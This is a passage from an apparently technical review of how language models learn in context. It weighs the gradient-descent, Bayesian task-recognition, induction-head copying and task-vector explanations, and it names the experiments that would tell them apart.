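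Of the methods tested, the linear n-gram predictor, using the last four symbols, had the strongest effect across both kinds of process. Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models learn "gradient-descent-like approximations" based on a limited window of recent symbols. The evidence for the limited window is fairly good, but the evidence for gradient descent is much weaker because they altered the predictor's output, which doesn't depend on how the predictor was fitted. Gradient descent and ridge regression can lead to nearly the same linear predictor. Dai, Gao and colleagues could also read the predictor's weights from the late layers, which is closer to what the theory requires. Testing for gradient descent would require altering these weights partway through the sequence and checking whether the model corrects them over the following symbols at the rate gradient descent predicts.

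### Rival explanations and their predictions

Other accounts of in-context learning do not involve gradient descent. Their predictions overlap with those of the gradient descent account and with one another, so only tests where the predictions differ can help distinguish the accounts.

The Bayesian account holds that a model learns many tasks in training and uses the demonstrations to recognize the current one. If so, a few examples can be enough for a familiar task, and an instruction with no examples can also help. Both are true of language models, and the second is hard to explain as descent on a loss over examples. Shen and colleagues favour task recognition partly because fine-tuning LLaMA on 8 news articles gave only 42% accuracy, compared with 69% on 512. Prompting achieved comparable accuracy with far fewer articles. However, fine-tuning for 200 passes on 8 examples is likely to overfit,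 so the comparison probably understates what gradient descent can do.

Recognizing the task can't fully explain how a model does regression. In Vacareanu and colleagues' experiments, the coefficients were random numbers between 0 and 100, so a model that recognized a linear regression problem still had to work them out from the examples. Bayesian inference can also include this step, and it then often gives the same answers as an optimizer, as in ridge regression.

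The induction-head account, in which the model copies from similar examples, makes a clearer prediction. Given the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3, copying the nearest example's label gives 4, while fitting a line gives 6. The standard method closest to copying is nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the labels of the most similar examples. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 consistently outperformed it on Vacareanu and colleagues' linear tasks, so simple copying can't explain their results. Copying remains a plausible explanation for classification, where the correct label usually appears in the prompt.

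Another proposal is that the model compresses the demonstrations into a *task vector*, which then steers its answer. If so, inserting this vector into a run without demonstrations should make the model perform the task on new queries. Transferring all the implicit weights could have the same result, but their effect should vary with the query. For example, changing an implicit weight from 0 to 2 raises the prediction by 2 at x = 1 and by 6 at x = 3. Adding a fixed vector just before a linear readout would raise both predictions equally. The difference is less clear when the vector is added earlier in the network, because later layers can make its effect depend on the query too.
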